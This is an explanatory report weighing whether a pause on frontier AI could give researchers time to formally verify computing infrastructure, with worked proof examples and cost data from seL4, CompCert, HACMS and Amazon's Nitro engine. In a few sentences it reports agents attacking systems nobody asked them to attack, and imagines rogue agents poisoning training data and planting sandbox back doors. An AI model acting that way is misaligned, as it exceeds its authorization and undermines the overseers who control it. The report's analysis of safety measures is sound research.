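# Could a pause on frontier AI buy time for research into provably safe computing infrastructure?

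## Formal verification, provable security and AI pauses in brief

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer program or chip design meets a written specification, with another program checking each step of the proof. The field developed in the 1980s, and for most of its history engineers applied it to small components where a mistake would have serious consequences. It now has a wider audience because AI models can find and exploit flaws in real software, and neither a person nor an AI can exploit a kind of flaw that a program has been proven not to have. Some researchers therefore argue for a pause on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the work of building stronger ones) to allow time to formally verify the computers society depends on. Their argument uses terms from software engineering, cryptography and AI policy, some of which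 have more than one meaning.

### Copying bytes into a buffer

Almost every program copies bytes from one stretch of memory to another, for instance when a message arrives from the network. Suppose a program copies *n* bytes into a buffer with room for *m* bytes. If *n* exceeds *m* and nothing stops the copying, the surplus bytes overwrite whatever sits next to the buffer, and an attacker who chose those bytes may gain control of the program. This is called a buffer overflow, and it is one of the memory-safety errors, in which a program accesses memory that it never reserved, has already released, or has run past the end of. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay on where proofs would be most useful, attributes 70% of all security vulnerabilities to memory-safety errors.

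A proof starts from a specification, a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. In words: if the buffer has room for *n* bytes, and source and buffer do not overlap, then afterwards the first *n* bytes of the buffer equal the *n* bytes that the source held at the start, and nothing else has changed. In symbols, writing src and dst for the contents of source and buffer before the copying and dst′ for the buffer afterwards:

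```
requires   0 ≤ n ≤ m
           src holds at least n bytes, dst holds m bytes
           src and dst do not overlap
ensures    for all k with 0 ≤ k < n:  dst′[k] = src[k]
           all the caller's other memory keeps its old contents
```

The caller must satisfy the "requires" lines. If a caller asks for 20 bytes in a 16-byte buffer, the proof guarantees nothing. Gustedt (2026), in *Interfaces with contracts alongside Annex K*, proposed writing such conditions, including *n* ≤ *m* and the ban on overlap, into the declarations of C's library functions, where a compiler or the running program could check them. Those checks catch bad calls but do not by themselves prove anything about the loop inside the routine.

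The "ensures" lines need just as much care. In October 2008, a user of Frama-C, a tool for proving properties of C programs, posted a copy routine to the Frama-C-discuss mailing list. The specification required only that the two arrays match, entry by entry, at the end, so a routine that filled both with zeros would have met it. The user had written about a different problem, which was that the proof failed. The cause was possible overlap between the arrays, and a developer replied that the tool proved the code right away once it treated them as separate regions. Overlap can break the routine. For example, copying the bytes A, B, C one place to the right, starting from the left, gives A, A, A, because the first write destroys B before the routine has read it.

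The code sets a counter *i* to 0, copies src[*i*] to dst[*i*], adds one to *i*, and repeats as long as *i* < *n*. A common mistake is to write *i* ≤ *n*, which copies one byte too many. A test runs the routine on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. With *n* = 4 and *m* = 16, the faulty routine passes a test that compares only the first four bytes, since the fifth byte stays inside the buffer. With *n* = *m* = 16, the extra byte falls outside the buffer, but it may land somewhere harmless, so that the program keeps running.

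More tests help, but the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can show the presence of bugs, never their absence. An essay on that remark, *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, notes an exception. If a function has finitely many inputs, trying all of them amounts to a proof. This is impractical for the copy routine, because a 16-byte source alone can hold 2¹²⁸ different values.

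A proof covers all of them at once, for every *n* and *m* that the specification allows. The usual method is to find an invariant, a statement that stays true each time round the loop. Here the invariant is that 0 ≤ *i* ≤ *n*, the first *i* bytes have arrived correctly, and nothing else has changed. At the start *i* is 0, so no byte needs to have arrived yet. Each pass copies byte *i*, and the write stays inside the buffer because *i* < *n* ≤ *m*. When the loop stops, *i* equals *n*, so the invariant then matches the specification. The documentation for F\*, a programming language built for proofs, includes a copy routine that uses essentially this invariant, simplified so that both buffers have exactly *n* bytes.

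With the slip, the argument breaks at an identifiable step. The prover would have to show *i* < *m* from only *i* ≤ *n* and *n* ≤ *m*, but *i* < *m* is false when all three numbers are equal. *AutoSOUP* (Amusuo, Le Lievre and colleagues, 2026) illustrates automatic checking with the same mistake in a loop that fills a ten-entry buffer. The checker explores every run of the program up to a set length. It finds the bug if the engineer lets the record count go up to ten, but misses it if the engineer assumes the count is below ten.

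### The proof assistant and what it leaves to trust

Anyone can check the argument about the loop in a minute, but proofs about real systems run to thousands of mostly tedious lines, and human referees would miss things. A proof assistant, such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq), is software for writing proofs and checking them by machine. For the copy routine, an engineer would enter the code, the specification and the invariant. Automated search would fill in the arithmetic, and a small program called the kernel would check each step against the rules of logic. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that faults in the search tools do no harm, because the kernel rejects invalid proofs. The kernel would also reject an invalid proof written by an untrusted AI model.

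Proof-checking kernels can be very small. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, describes a checker of under 2,700 lines for proofs about machine code. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) mentions a 300-line Python checker for mathematics in general.

*Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) describes what a proof assistant's kernel certifies as "a conditional", meaning that the conclusion follows if the assumptions hold. The kernel cannot check whether the assumptions are true of the world or whether the conclusion is the one anybody wanted. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) directed a group of AI agents that wrote proofs for software and parts of a chip. Hickey never read the proofs, which left two questions about each result: whether it checked and whether the statement was the intended one.

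The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold, including parts that nobody has verified. *QED at Large* traces the idea to a 1981 paper by John Rushby and divides the base into formal models of components, components without a formal model, and the tools that check the proofs. For the copy routine, these would include a mathematical model of the processor, the linker that joins the compiled routine to the rest of the program, and the kernel of the proof assistant. *SoK* (2026), a review of verification tools for cryptographic proof systems, adds the theorem's wording to the base, because the kernel can accept a proof of a misstated theorem even if it doesn't establish the intended guarantee.

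### Provable security

The proof about the copy routine holds against an attacker with any amount of computing power. Most cryptography can't offer that guarantee, because an attacker with unlimited time can try every key. Cryptographers instead prove that breaking a scheme is at least as hard as solving some mathematical problem, such as factoring a very large number. This weaker guarantee is called provable security. It depends on a hardness assumption, which is the unproven belief that the problem has no efficient solution.

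The proof takes the form of a reduction. Suppose an attacker A breaks scheme S. The cryptographer describes a program B that takes an instance of the hard problem P, disguises it as the data that A expects to see, runs A on it, and converts A's success into a solution of P. So an attacker who breaks the scheme could be used to solve problem P, and if P has no efficient solution, the scheme has no efficient attacker. Barthe (2026), in *Formalization of Security*, gives the ideal shape. Write *p* for a probability of success and *t* for a running time; then

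*p*(A) ≤ *p*(B) + ε  and  *t*(B) ≤ *t*(A) + δ,

where ε and δ are very small. Suppose that no program can solve P within a year with a probability above 2⁻⁴⁰, and that ε is 2⁻⁶⁰. An attacker with slightly under a year then has a chance of about one in a trillion. Many reductions are looser than this and multiply *p*(B) by some factor. With a factor of 2³⁰, the same assumption about P allows the attacker a chance of about one in a thousand, which few people would accept for a bank.

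A reduction concerns the scheme as a mathematical object. The program that implements the scheme may still contain a buffer overflow, and ruling that out takes ordinary formal verification. Cryptographers also use proof assistants to check reductions, which Barthe calls "complex and error-prone".

### From the chip to the application

The copy routine is so far only source code. To run it, a compiler has to translate it into machine instructions, an operating system has to give it memory, and a chip has to execute the instructions. Provable infrastructure means hardware, operating systems, compilers, cryptography and networks whose key security properties have formal proofs. These properties differ between layers.

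| Layer | What a proved property would look like |
|---|---|
| Processor | Every instruction does what the architecture's specification lays down, and timing reveals nothing about secret data beyond what a stated rule allows. |
| Operating-system kernel, or hypervisor (software that divides one machine among several operating systems) | A program can read or change another program's memory only where the security policy permits it. |
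| Compiler | The machine code behaves as the source program does. |
| Cryptographic library | The code computes the function in the published standard, and neither its branches nor the memory addresses it uses depend on the key. |
| Network protocol | An attacker who can intercept, alter and forge messages still cannot learn the session key or pose as one of the parties. |
| Application | The property depends on the purpose: a hospital database, say, shows a patient's record only to staff whom the access rules name. |

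Barthe describes isolation between programs mathematically as noninterference. The definition compares two runs of a machine whose starting states differ only in their secrets, so an attacker cannot tell them apart at first. If the attacker can never tell them apart as they run, no secret has leaked. Because the property concerns pairs of runs, observing a single run cannot show whether it holds.

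Proofs at neighbouring layers depend on each other. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) states that if CompCert, a verified C compiler, successfully compiles a program with no undefined behaviour, the assembly code has the same observable behaviour as the source. A copy routine that overflows its buffer has undefined behaviour, so the theorem does not cover it. A proof that the routine cannot overflow therefore supplies a condition that the compiler's theorem needs.

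The specification between two layers also has two roles. *Isla*, a tool for working with processor specifications, describes the architecture specification as both the assumption on which software proofs rest and the standard that the hardware must meet. If the software and hardware teams work from slightly different versions, both proofs can be correct and the machine can still fail. Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues (2021), in *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System*, addressed this for a small device by putting application, drivers, compiler and processor into a single proof. Joining layers also shrinks the trusted computing base. *Granite* (2026), which presents a method for verifying processors, lists a specification of about 700 lines among the things its users must trust, but they no longer have to trust it once a software proof connects to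 it from above.

### Three meanings of "provably safe"

Writers on AI use "provably safe" for very different kinds of claim. Some are about computing infrastructure, for example that an operating system's kernel keeps programs isolated from each other, whatever those programs are. Others are about an AI system's outputs or actions, for example that a DNA sequence it is about to order satisfies a safety rule. Still others are about an AI's goals, and proving these would require a mathematical definition of a goal and a way to find one in a trained network.

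Tegmark and Omohundro combine the first two. They want secure hardware that will not act until an AI has supplied a proof that the action is safe, and they stress that such a proof holds whether or not the AI shares human aims. They contrast this with alignment work, which tries to shape the AI's own behaviour. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) is mainly about behaviour. It calls for a safety specification, a verifier and a "world model", a mathematical description of the surroundings in which the AI acts. Proving that an action harms nobody is much harder than proving something about a kernel, because the world model must cover whatever the action touches, possibly including people, while a kernel proof needs a model of a processor, which engineers designed and documented.

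These meanings are easy to confuse. The *Expert Survey* (2025) of research priorities groups formal verification of AI models with decision theory and the study of incentives under "provable safety". In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) rank "formal verification of security properties" ninth in importance and describe it as preventing dangerous AI actions such as unauthorized exfiltration. That description could fit either a proof about the server or a proof about the AI's actions. AI that writes proved code is another borderline case. If the code is an operating system, the result is proved infrastructure regardless of who or what wrote it.

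This report is about whether a pause could give researchers time to make computing infrastructure provably safe. Someone can think that nobody will ever prove anything useful about an AI's goals and still want a formally verified kernel in every power station. Proofs about an AI's actions or goals are relevant here only where an author connects them to infrastructure.

### Pause, pacing and conditional pause

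A pause stops work that makes frontier AI more capable, either for a set time or until some condition is met. Existing models may stay in use. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. A conditional pause is a commitment to pause if a stated condition occurs.

Usage in the policy debate is looser. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define pacing as moderating when AIs above a given capability level arrive in a jurisdiction, which could include a temporary halt. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies, asks for the tools to slow down and for "the option to buy time", but doesn't commit anyone to using either. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI labs went further in September 2026 and endorsed a slower pace of development.

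Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, supports pacing now and a conditional pause that would be triggered by the company's own judgement. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes him as calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but adding that the company would stop if it no longer believed it possible to build AI safely.

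## The argument for spending a pause on provable infrastructure

A pause on frontier AI makes computers harder to break into only if people use the time to secure them. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who has written about provable safety since 2013, made this point in August 2024, when readers were questioning a list of projects he and Ben Goldhaber had drawn up. The list came with a warning that a pause would be unstable, since China or another country could speed up while the United States paused. Wei Dai, who doubted the whole approach after seeing how often security proofs in cryptography turn out to be wrong, asked how such modest projects could be an alternative to pausing.

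Omohundro replied that a pause would be great if it were possible. He had signed the 2023 open letter that called for one, and he thought the letter had started a good discussion without slowing AI down. He expected a pause to gain a short extension at best, because pauses are unstable. The extension would have long-term value only if people used it, and he wanted them to work out all the pieces that provable safety requires.

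Applied to computing infrastructure, the argument has six premises:

1. Attacks by AI, or by people using AI, will overwhelm today's infrastructure.
2. Only systems with proven security will withstand an attacker more capable than the people who built them.
3. Building such systems takes research that will not finish in time at the current pace of AI.
4. A pause gives researchers more time.
5. The pause lasts long enough for them to produce something usable.
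6. What they produce keeps its value after the pause ends.

The full conclusion needs all six premises. If each has an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all six are true is about 26%.

The premises about time can be written as an inequality. Suppose researchers need *T* months, AI that can overwhelm today's infrastructure would arrive in *D* months without a pause, and a pause delays it by *P* months. The pause makes the difference between finishing in time and finishing too late when

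*D* < *T* ≤ *D* + *P*.

The pause makes the difference only if the researchers would finish too late without it (*T* > *D*) but in time with it (*T* ≤ *D* + *P*). If *D* = 12 and *T* = 30, a six-month pause is too short and an 18-month pause is just long enough. Real research is less all-or-nothing than this, since a pause too short to build a new operating system might still be long enough to write its specification.

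### Provable hardware and provable contracts

The technical programme comes from Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 paper "Provably safe systems: the only path to controllable AGI". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work.) They start from the principle that no attacker, however intelligent, can prove a false statement or do what is provably impossible. Finding a proof may mean searching a space that grows exponentially with the proof's length, so they would have powerful, untrusted AI search for proofs and small, trusted machines check them.

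One building block is proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. A program comes with a proof that it will satisfy some specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. The copy routine from the previous section could carry a proof that it never writes outside its buffer. The computer's owner would then not need to trust whoever wrote the routine. Necula originally applied the idea to modest properties such as type safety, which means that a program never treats one kind of data as another. Tegmark and Omohundro think machine learning can now find proofs of much more complicated properties.

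Their secure hardware applies the same idea to physical actions by enforcing a set of formal rules, which they call a provable contract. For example, a DNA synthesis machine would run only if its controller verified evidence that the request complies with the rules. That evidence might be a proof, a cryptographic signature or a zero-knowledge proof (one that shows a statement is true and reveals nothing else). Ordinary contracts rely on the threat of a court case, but this device is supposed to be physically unable to break the rules. Because someone might open the case and rewire it, Omohundro also wants the hardware to sense tampering and erase its cryptographic keys. A further layer, the meta-contract, governs changes to the rules, for example by specifying a vote.

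The paper uses "provable hardware" to mean any device that such a contract controls. A provable graphics processor would run only code that carries a suitable proof. Tegmark and Omohundro describe a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, has a laboratory make it and spreads it by drone. In their scheme, the design software, the data centre's processors, the DNA synthesizer and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so any one of them could stop the plot.

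Much of this goes well beyond computing infrastructure and would need world models that nobody has, such as one of human biology. But the paper also lists easier problems to solve first, such as making it impossible to get into a computer without valid credentials, a specification it calls "quite easy" to write. One of the paper's own examples suggests a difficulty. It notes that for 15 years, the code that guarded American nuclear missiles against unauthorized launch was 00000000. A theorem that nobody could launch a missile without the code might have been true of that system, but it would have offered very little protection.

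They prioritize nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then the processors that run advanced AI, the factories that make them and the supply chains behind those factories. They add that control over the processors could limit how fast frontier AI advances. If so, a pause might produce hardware that makes later slowdowns easier to enforce, though the first pause would have to be enforced without it.

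### Evidence that would break each premise

There is already good evidence that AI can attack real software. In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, Dawn Song, a vice-president for AI research at Meta, said that frontier agents find and exploit real vulnerabilities in two tests, CyberGym and ExploitGym. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) reacted to an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked machines) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

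However, defenders can run the same models on their own code and may find flaws before attackers do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects well-built AI to be among the best tools for defence. If serious break-ins became rarer over several generations of stronger models, today's infrastructure would be withstanding attacks, and the case for rebuilding it would be weak.

The argument for spending a pause on proofs needs only the claim that they would give more protection than other uses of the same months, such as rewriting old code in memory-safe languages or disconnecting power stations from the internet. Tegmark and Omohundro make a stronger claim, that if no proof of safety exists, a malicious AGI will very likely find a vulnerability and exploit it. Yet a small program can be free of flaws without anyone having proved it. They come close to granting this when they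 distinguish a world that turns out to be safe from one where people have very good reason to believe it is. Even the weaker claim would fail if strong models broke into formally verified systems about as often as into carefully tested ones, by going through parts that the proofs did not cover.

The argument could fail if the research takes either too little time or too much. If AI could write the specifications, code and proofs in a few weeks, *T* would be smaller than *D* and no pause would be necessary. In the 2024 discussion, one reader said that even with powerful AI assistance the whole programme would need something like a Manhattan Project lasting 5 to 10 years. Omohundro replied that AI systems would do most of the work, and that people could meanwhile decide what they wanted built.

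A smaller case from the same discussion suggests that the research may lack something other than time. Goldhaber and Omohundro's list included a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody could pick it, and a sceptic and a supporter agreed to bet on whether anyone would make one. The supporter later put the chance below 10% because no relevant project had started after about six months. This is only one example, but a pause in frontier AI would not have helped a project that nobody had started.

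A pause also has to hold back attackers without holding back researchers. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes "safety progress", the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely, from "capability restraint", the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. A pause is a form of capability restraint, and it gains nothing lasting unless safety progress continues during it. A pause could fail if attackers kept improving, either by getting more out of existing models or by stealing a model and developing it further. It could also fail if its rules cut verification researchers off from the compute and AI models they use.

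Omohundro has a low opinion of pauses, which is a problem for the premise that one would last long enough. If the work takes five years and the pause collapses after one, most of the old infrastructure will still be in use. His case is stronger for smaller projects. The 2024 list includes several that might take only months: a shared library of specifications, translators between proof languages, and small demonstration networks with proofs from the hardware up. He and Goldhaber expected governments to want secure infrastructure only after an AI-powered attack had brought down something like the power grid, and they wanted plans ready by then. On this reading, a short pause needs only to produce designs that others can copy in an emergency, rather than replace everything.

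The argument assumes that the results would last. A correct theorem about one version of a program stays true, and no later AI can refute it, but programmers keep changing programs, and the proof may not hold for the changed code. The assumption would fail if, a few years later, most of the proved systems had gradually returned to unproved code or their owners had switched to cheaper products. Chips would also accumulate during a pause, and this compute overhang could speed up AI progress afterwards and cancel part of the gain.

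### What the pause and pacing proposals want the time for

Most of the prominent proposals for a pause would use the time for something other than provable infrastructure. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which Omohundro signed, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked them to use that time to develop shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit.

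The July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* comes closer, describing an option to buy time to "address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight". It does not mention formal verification, and "security measures" could mean anything from guards at a data centre to a verified operating system. The signatories make a narrower request, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. They do not ask for any particular programme of security research. Senior executives, including Amodei, also signed the statement (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

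In September, Amodei said he thinks companies could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if they had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability and spent it on alignment. He also wants time for public debate. Under his version of pacing, companies would take long enough to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

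Amodei's November essay outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI systems that build their successors, and pacing of the frontier in general. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads Amodei as believing that operational excellence and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable, and complains that he asserts this more than he argues for it. If Amodei is right, extra time is best spent working carefully on the models that companies are already building, and provably safe computing infrastructure seems less urgent.

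The speed limit includes a waiting period, which Patel (2026) describes in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*. For 60 to 90 days at first, and perhaps much longer later, a company may not use a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, supports the waiting period but wants the model to be in public use for at least 90 days of it. He expects public use to help companies improve alignment, alert governments and the public, and stop the leading company from gaining too much power in secret.

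Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, puts much more weight on security. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he argued as a private citizen that companies should pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their research secrets and their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Otherwise, he fears, a foreign government could steal the most powerful systems midway through their development, and the companies would have to keep going even if they saw their own models going wrong. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes the proposal as a pause until both security and alignment are ready.

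Of all these proposals, Christiano's fits the infrastructure argument best. The pause would end only when companies had reached a certain level of security, so it would last long enough for that work unless it collapsed under pressure. The job is also much smaller than Omohundro's, because it covers the computers of a handful of companies and leaves out banks, hospitals and voting machines. Formal verification could help, for instance by proving that the servers holding the model weights keep programs isolated from each other, but it would do little to stop an employee from selling secrets.

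Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project want the longest delay. They would pause AI R&D as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. They think it will take many years to make the risk very small, and they doubt that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligent AI. A slowdown that long would leave time for a lot of verification, even on the 5-to-10-year estimate.

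### Does infrastructure answer "what would you do with the extra time?"

Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because nobody had a good answer to "what would you do with the extra time?" Models then could barely act as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. Studying their alignment, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The essay *AI pause will likely backfire* similarly objected that, during a pause, researchers would have to test their alignment ideas on models like GPT-4.

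Provable infrastructure is a good answer to both. Researchers can verify that an operating-system kernel isolates programs correctly by working on the kernel itself, without a dangerous AI in the laboratory. Kernels, compilers and processors were all available for study in 2023. Researchers also had a substantial example of success in seL4, a small operating-system kernel that people had formally verified with what Tegmark and Omohundro called "gargantuan effort".

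If researchers don't need stronger models, they can start today, and they could have started in 2023. Starting early and hiring more people both reduce *T*, and neither requires an agreement among rival companies or governments. A pause demands much more, so it is worthwhile only if *T* still exceeds *D* after researchers have taken both steps. Supporters of the argument therefore need to show either that more money and people would barely speed up verification, or that its backers will find more of both once a pause begins.

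Infrastructure is also only a partial answer to the dangers that led to the calls for pacing. Patel worries that a group of rogue agents inside a company's data centre could poison the training data of future models and leave back doors in the sandboxes, the sealed environments in which AI systems run. A formally verified sandbox would deal with many of the back doors. It would do nothing about the poisoned data, because a model can learn the wrong things from its training data even on a computer that runs exactly as specified. Verified software would leave fewer machines for Amodei's botnet to hijack, but only once their owners had installed it. Someone who mainly fears misaligned AI would reasonably want most of the extra time to go to alignment, with infrastructure as a second line of defence.

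Alignment research and verification may compete less than they seem to, since alignment needs machine-learning researchers and verification mostly needs specialists in formal methods. The waiting period that Patel describes would allow both. For 60 or 90 days, a company couldn't use its newest model to develop a more capable one, but it could still use the model to write proofs for verifying an operating system.

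## What has been formally verified, and what it cost

The time *T* that researchers would need depends on how much software they have to verify and how fast they can work. The best evidence on speed comes from a few projects with published figures for code size and labour, all completed before AI could write long proofs.

### A kernel, a compiler and some cryptography

seL4 is a microkernel, which means it contains only the code that needs full control of the hardware. Device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. It has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that the C code always follows an abstract specification of what each system call does.

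They did this in two steps, with an intermediate description of the kernel that included its data structures and algorithms. At each step, they showed that if the more detailed version and the more abstract one start in matching states, the two still match after any operation. So no program can crash the kernel, overflow one of its buffers or trap it in an endless loop, whatever arguments the program passes to a system call.

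Most of the work of verifying seL4 went into proving that every kernel operation preserves more than 150 invariants, such as the rule that every reference in use points to an object of the right type. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20, including 9 for reusable tools and libraries. The 200,000-line proof exposed 144 defects in the C code, after testing and use by students had found 16. microkerneldude's *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a blog post from the seL4 team, puts the total cost at under $400 per line of code, excluding the one-off tools, which is two to three times the cost of a comparable unverified kernel.

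The 2009 theorem assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were correct, and it covered a single processor core. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counts 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C as verified. The team later proved that the kernel enforces confidentiality and integrity, and that the compiled binary matches the C code, so users no longer had to trust the compiler. They also updated the proof as the kernel changed. One small system call took a day to write and less than a person-week to verify, while a large group of new features took 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify.

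CompCert, the verified C compiler, took less work. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, put its code and proof together at 42,000 lines and three person-years, though *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives six person-years for the proof. The specification is short because the output only has to behave as the source does. The compiler works in more than ten separate passes, each of which can have its own proof. The original proof left out the front end, which reads the C source, and assumed that its model of the processor was correct. Outside researchers used six years of processor time to generate test programs and found bugs in those two places, but none in the verified passes between them. Programs compiled with CompCert run about 12% slower than those compiled with GCC, a standard compiler, at a common optimization setting.

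The Firefox browser uses verified cryptographic code from HACL\*, a library written in F\* and translated to C. Its developers proved that the code is memory-safe, follows the published standards, and does not let secrets affect which branches it takes or which memory addresses it accesses. These guarantees still depend on the correctness of the F\* tools and of the compiler that turns the C into machine code.

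Even short cryptographic routines can need long proofs. Fisher and colleagues list a verified version of OpenSSL's code for HMAC, which authenticates messages, and for SHA-256, the hash function it uses. The 407 lines of code needed 14,400 lines of proof, and the verified version ran as fast as the original. They don't say how much labour it took.

### HACMS: attacking verified vehicles

In 2012, the US military's research agency, DARPA, started a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) to find out whether software built this way would keep out skilled attackers. The test vehicles included a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough for two people. Some teams rebuilt the vehicles' software, and a Red Team led by Draper Laboratory tried to break in.

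The Red Team had six weeks for each assessment. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that the team received the design documents, models, analysis results, source code and binaries. Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017) describes how the testers reverse-engineered the systems, monitored the data passing between components and wrote test inputs for each suspected weakness. They looked for ways to attack the systems remotely, and the rules excluded attacks on the hardware.

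At the start, they found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. To take over the quadcopter in flight, they told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and then sent their own commands.

The builders then replaced most of the quadcopter's software, much of it with code in a new memory-safe language. After 16 months they had about 80,000 lines of what they called high-assurance code. They had proved that the code was memory-safe and that the quadcopter would discard any malformed or unauthenticated message. The Red Team spent six weeks trying to break in and could not.

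In the second, harder phase, both aircraft now had a communications computer running seL4 with two compartments, one for the security-critical code and one for unverified software (Linux and a camera application). The Red Team received full administrator rights inside the Linux compartment, as if it had already broken in. It destroyed the camera application while the quadcopter was flying, but could not get out of the compartment or disturb the flight. The helicopter's flight-control computer still ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a correctness proof. Cofer and colleagues accepted this because the only outside route to that computer went through the one running seL4.

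The first phase does not show how much of the improvement came from the proofs and how much from the rewrite. The original quadcopter had no security, so authentication and a memory-safe language would have helped a great deal by themselves, and nobody attacked a carefully rewritten version without proofs for comparison. The second phase is better evidence for verification because the attackers started inside the machine and the property that stopped them was the one the seL4 team had proved. However, a government could spend much longer than six weeks attacking a valuable target, and Draper Laboratory reported that some vulnerabilities remained in the final vehicles.

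### Amazon's isolation engine

Amazon has since put a small verified core into commercial use. Its cloud business rents out virtual machines, and many customers share each physical server. The Nitro Isolation Engine is a Rust program that keeps the virtual machines isolated from one another. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains that the company's existing hypervisor also contained device drivers and business logic and was not designed for verification, so Amazon moved the isolation code into a separate component. The old hypervisor still controls which virtual machines to create and when to run them, but it must go through the engine for anything that touches a customer's data.

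The models and proofs for the Nitro Isolation Engine came to about 260,000 lines when Mulligan (2025) announced the project in December 2025. They had reached 330,000 lines by June 2026, when the engine became generally available on servers with Amazon's Graviton5 processor. The proofs establish memory safety, agreement with the specification and noninterference between virtual machines.

Mulligan described the correctness proof as covering "all operations", but later accounts give a narrower scope. Chong, Dockins and colleagues (2026) list as covered the calls that manage virtual machines, power management, various utility calls and part of the handling of memory faults. They still had to cover device management and the virtual interrupt controller. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, lists the Rust compiler and the hardware among the assumptions. The project shows that a company can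 ship a verified core, but it gives little indication of how much labour that takes, because none of these accounts reports person-years.

### Scaling seL4's effort up to Linux

Linux, the general-purpose kernel in most servers and phones, has about 40 million lines of code. The seL4 team spent 11 person-years on the proof itself, leaving out the reusable tools, for 7,500 verified lines. That is about 1.5 person-years per thousand lines. At the same rate, Linux would need

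(11 ÷ 7.5) × 40,000 ≈ 59,000 person-years.

Counting the tools raises this figure to about 107,000 person-years. Klein and colleagues expected a second kernel of the same kind to need only 6 person-years of proof, which lowers the figure to 32,000. For comparison, a 2008 estimate of the work of writing Linux, which was smaller then, was 7,500 person-years.

The rate of effort per line is unreliable because it varies widely between projects. In the figures Fisher and colleagues collected, a small hypervisor called certiKOS took half a person-year per thousand lines. RockSalt, which checks that untrusted code stays inside a sandbox, took almost two person-years for 100 lines.

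A linear estimate could be far too low because the parts of a kernel interact. If a kernel doubles in size and has twice as many operations and twice as many invariants, there are four times as many combinations to prove, because each operation must preserve each invariant. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* derives a similar square law from the findings that specifications grow in proportion to code and that proofs grow with the square of the specification. Wilson (2013), in *Formal Specifications Better Than Function Points for Code Sizing*, reviews a study of seL4 that found a strong relationship between the sizes of its specifications and its code. Under the square law, Linux would take about 310 million person-years to verify.

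That is a huge extrapolation, and seL4's own history gives some reason to doubt it. When the team added interrupts, page tables and address spaces, the prototype grew by 37%, and they changed 12% of the existing code. Under a square law, that growth would require about 88% more proof effort, but the team needed only 32% more. This is one case in a small kernel, and the new features required only minor changes to the old invariants. A change that breaks many invariants could require much more proof effort.

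Linux would also be harder to verify per line than seL4, whose designers made choices that simplified the proof. For example, they ran the kernel with interrupts mostly off and verified it for only one core. Linux runs on many cores, and its developers never wrote down most of the properties that a proof would need. Fisher and colleagues advise against verifying existing code because those properties are missing. Proofs about many cores are possible, and Columbia Engineering (2021) announced one for SeKVM, a hypervisor for cloud servers, but the multi-core version of seL4 remains unverified.

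Better tools reduce the work of verification. RockSalt's proof took 10,000 lines. *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System* (2025) describes a proof about another sandbox checker, for a different processor family, in which people wrote only about 20 lines by hand and automated solvers did the rest. The proof shows that no program the checker accepts can read memory outside its sandbox. Weaker properties take even less work to verify. Facebook's Infer tool can process millions of lines of code a day, but it rules out only a few kinds of error, such as null-pointer exceptions.

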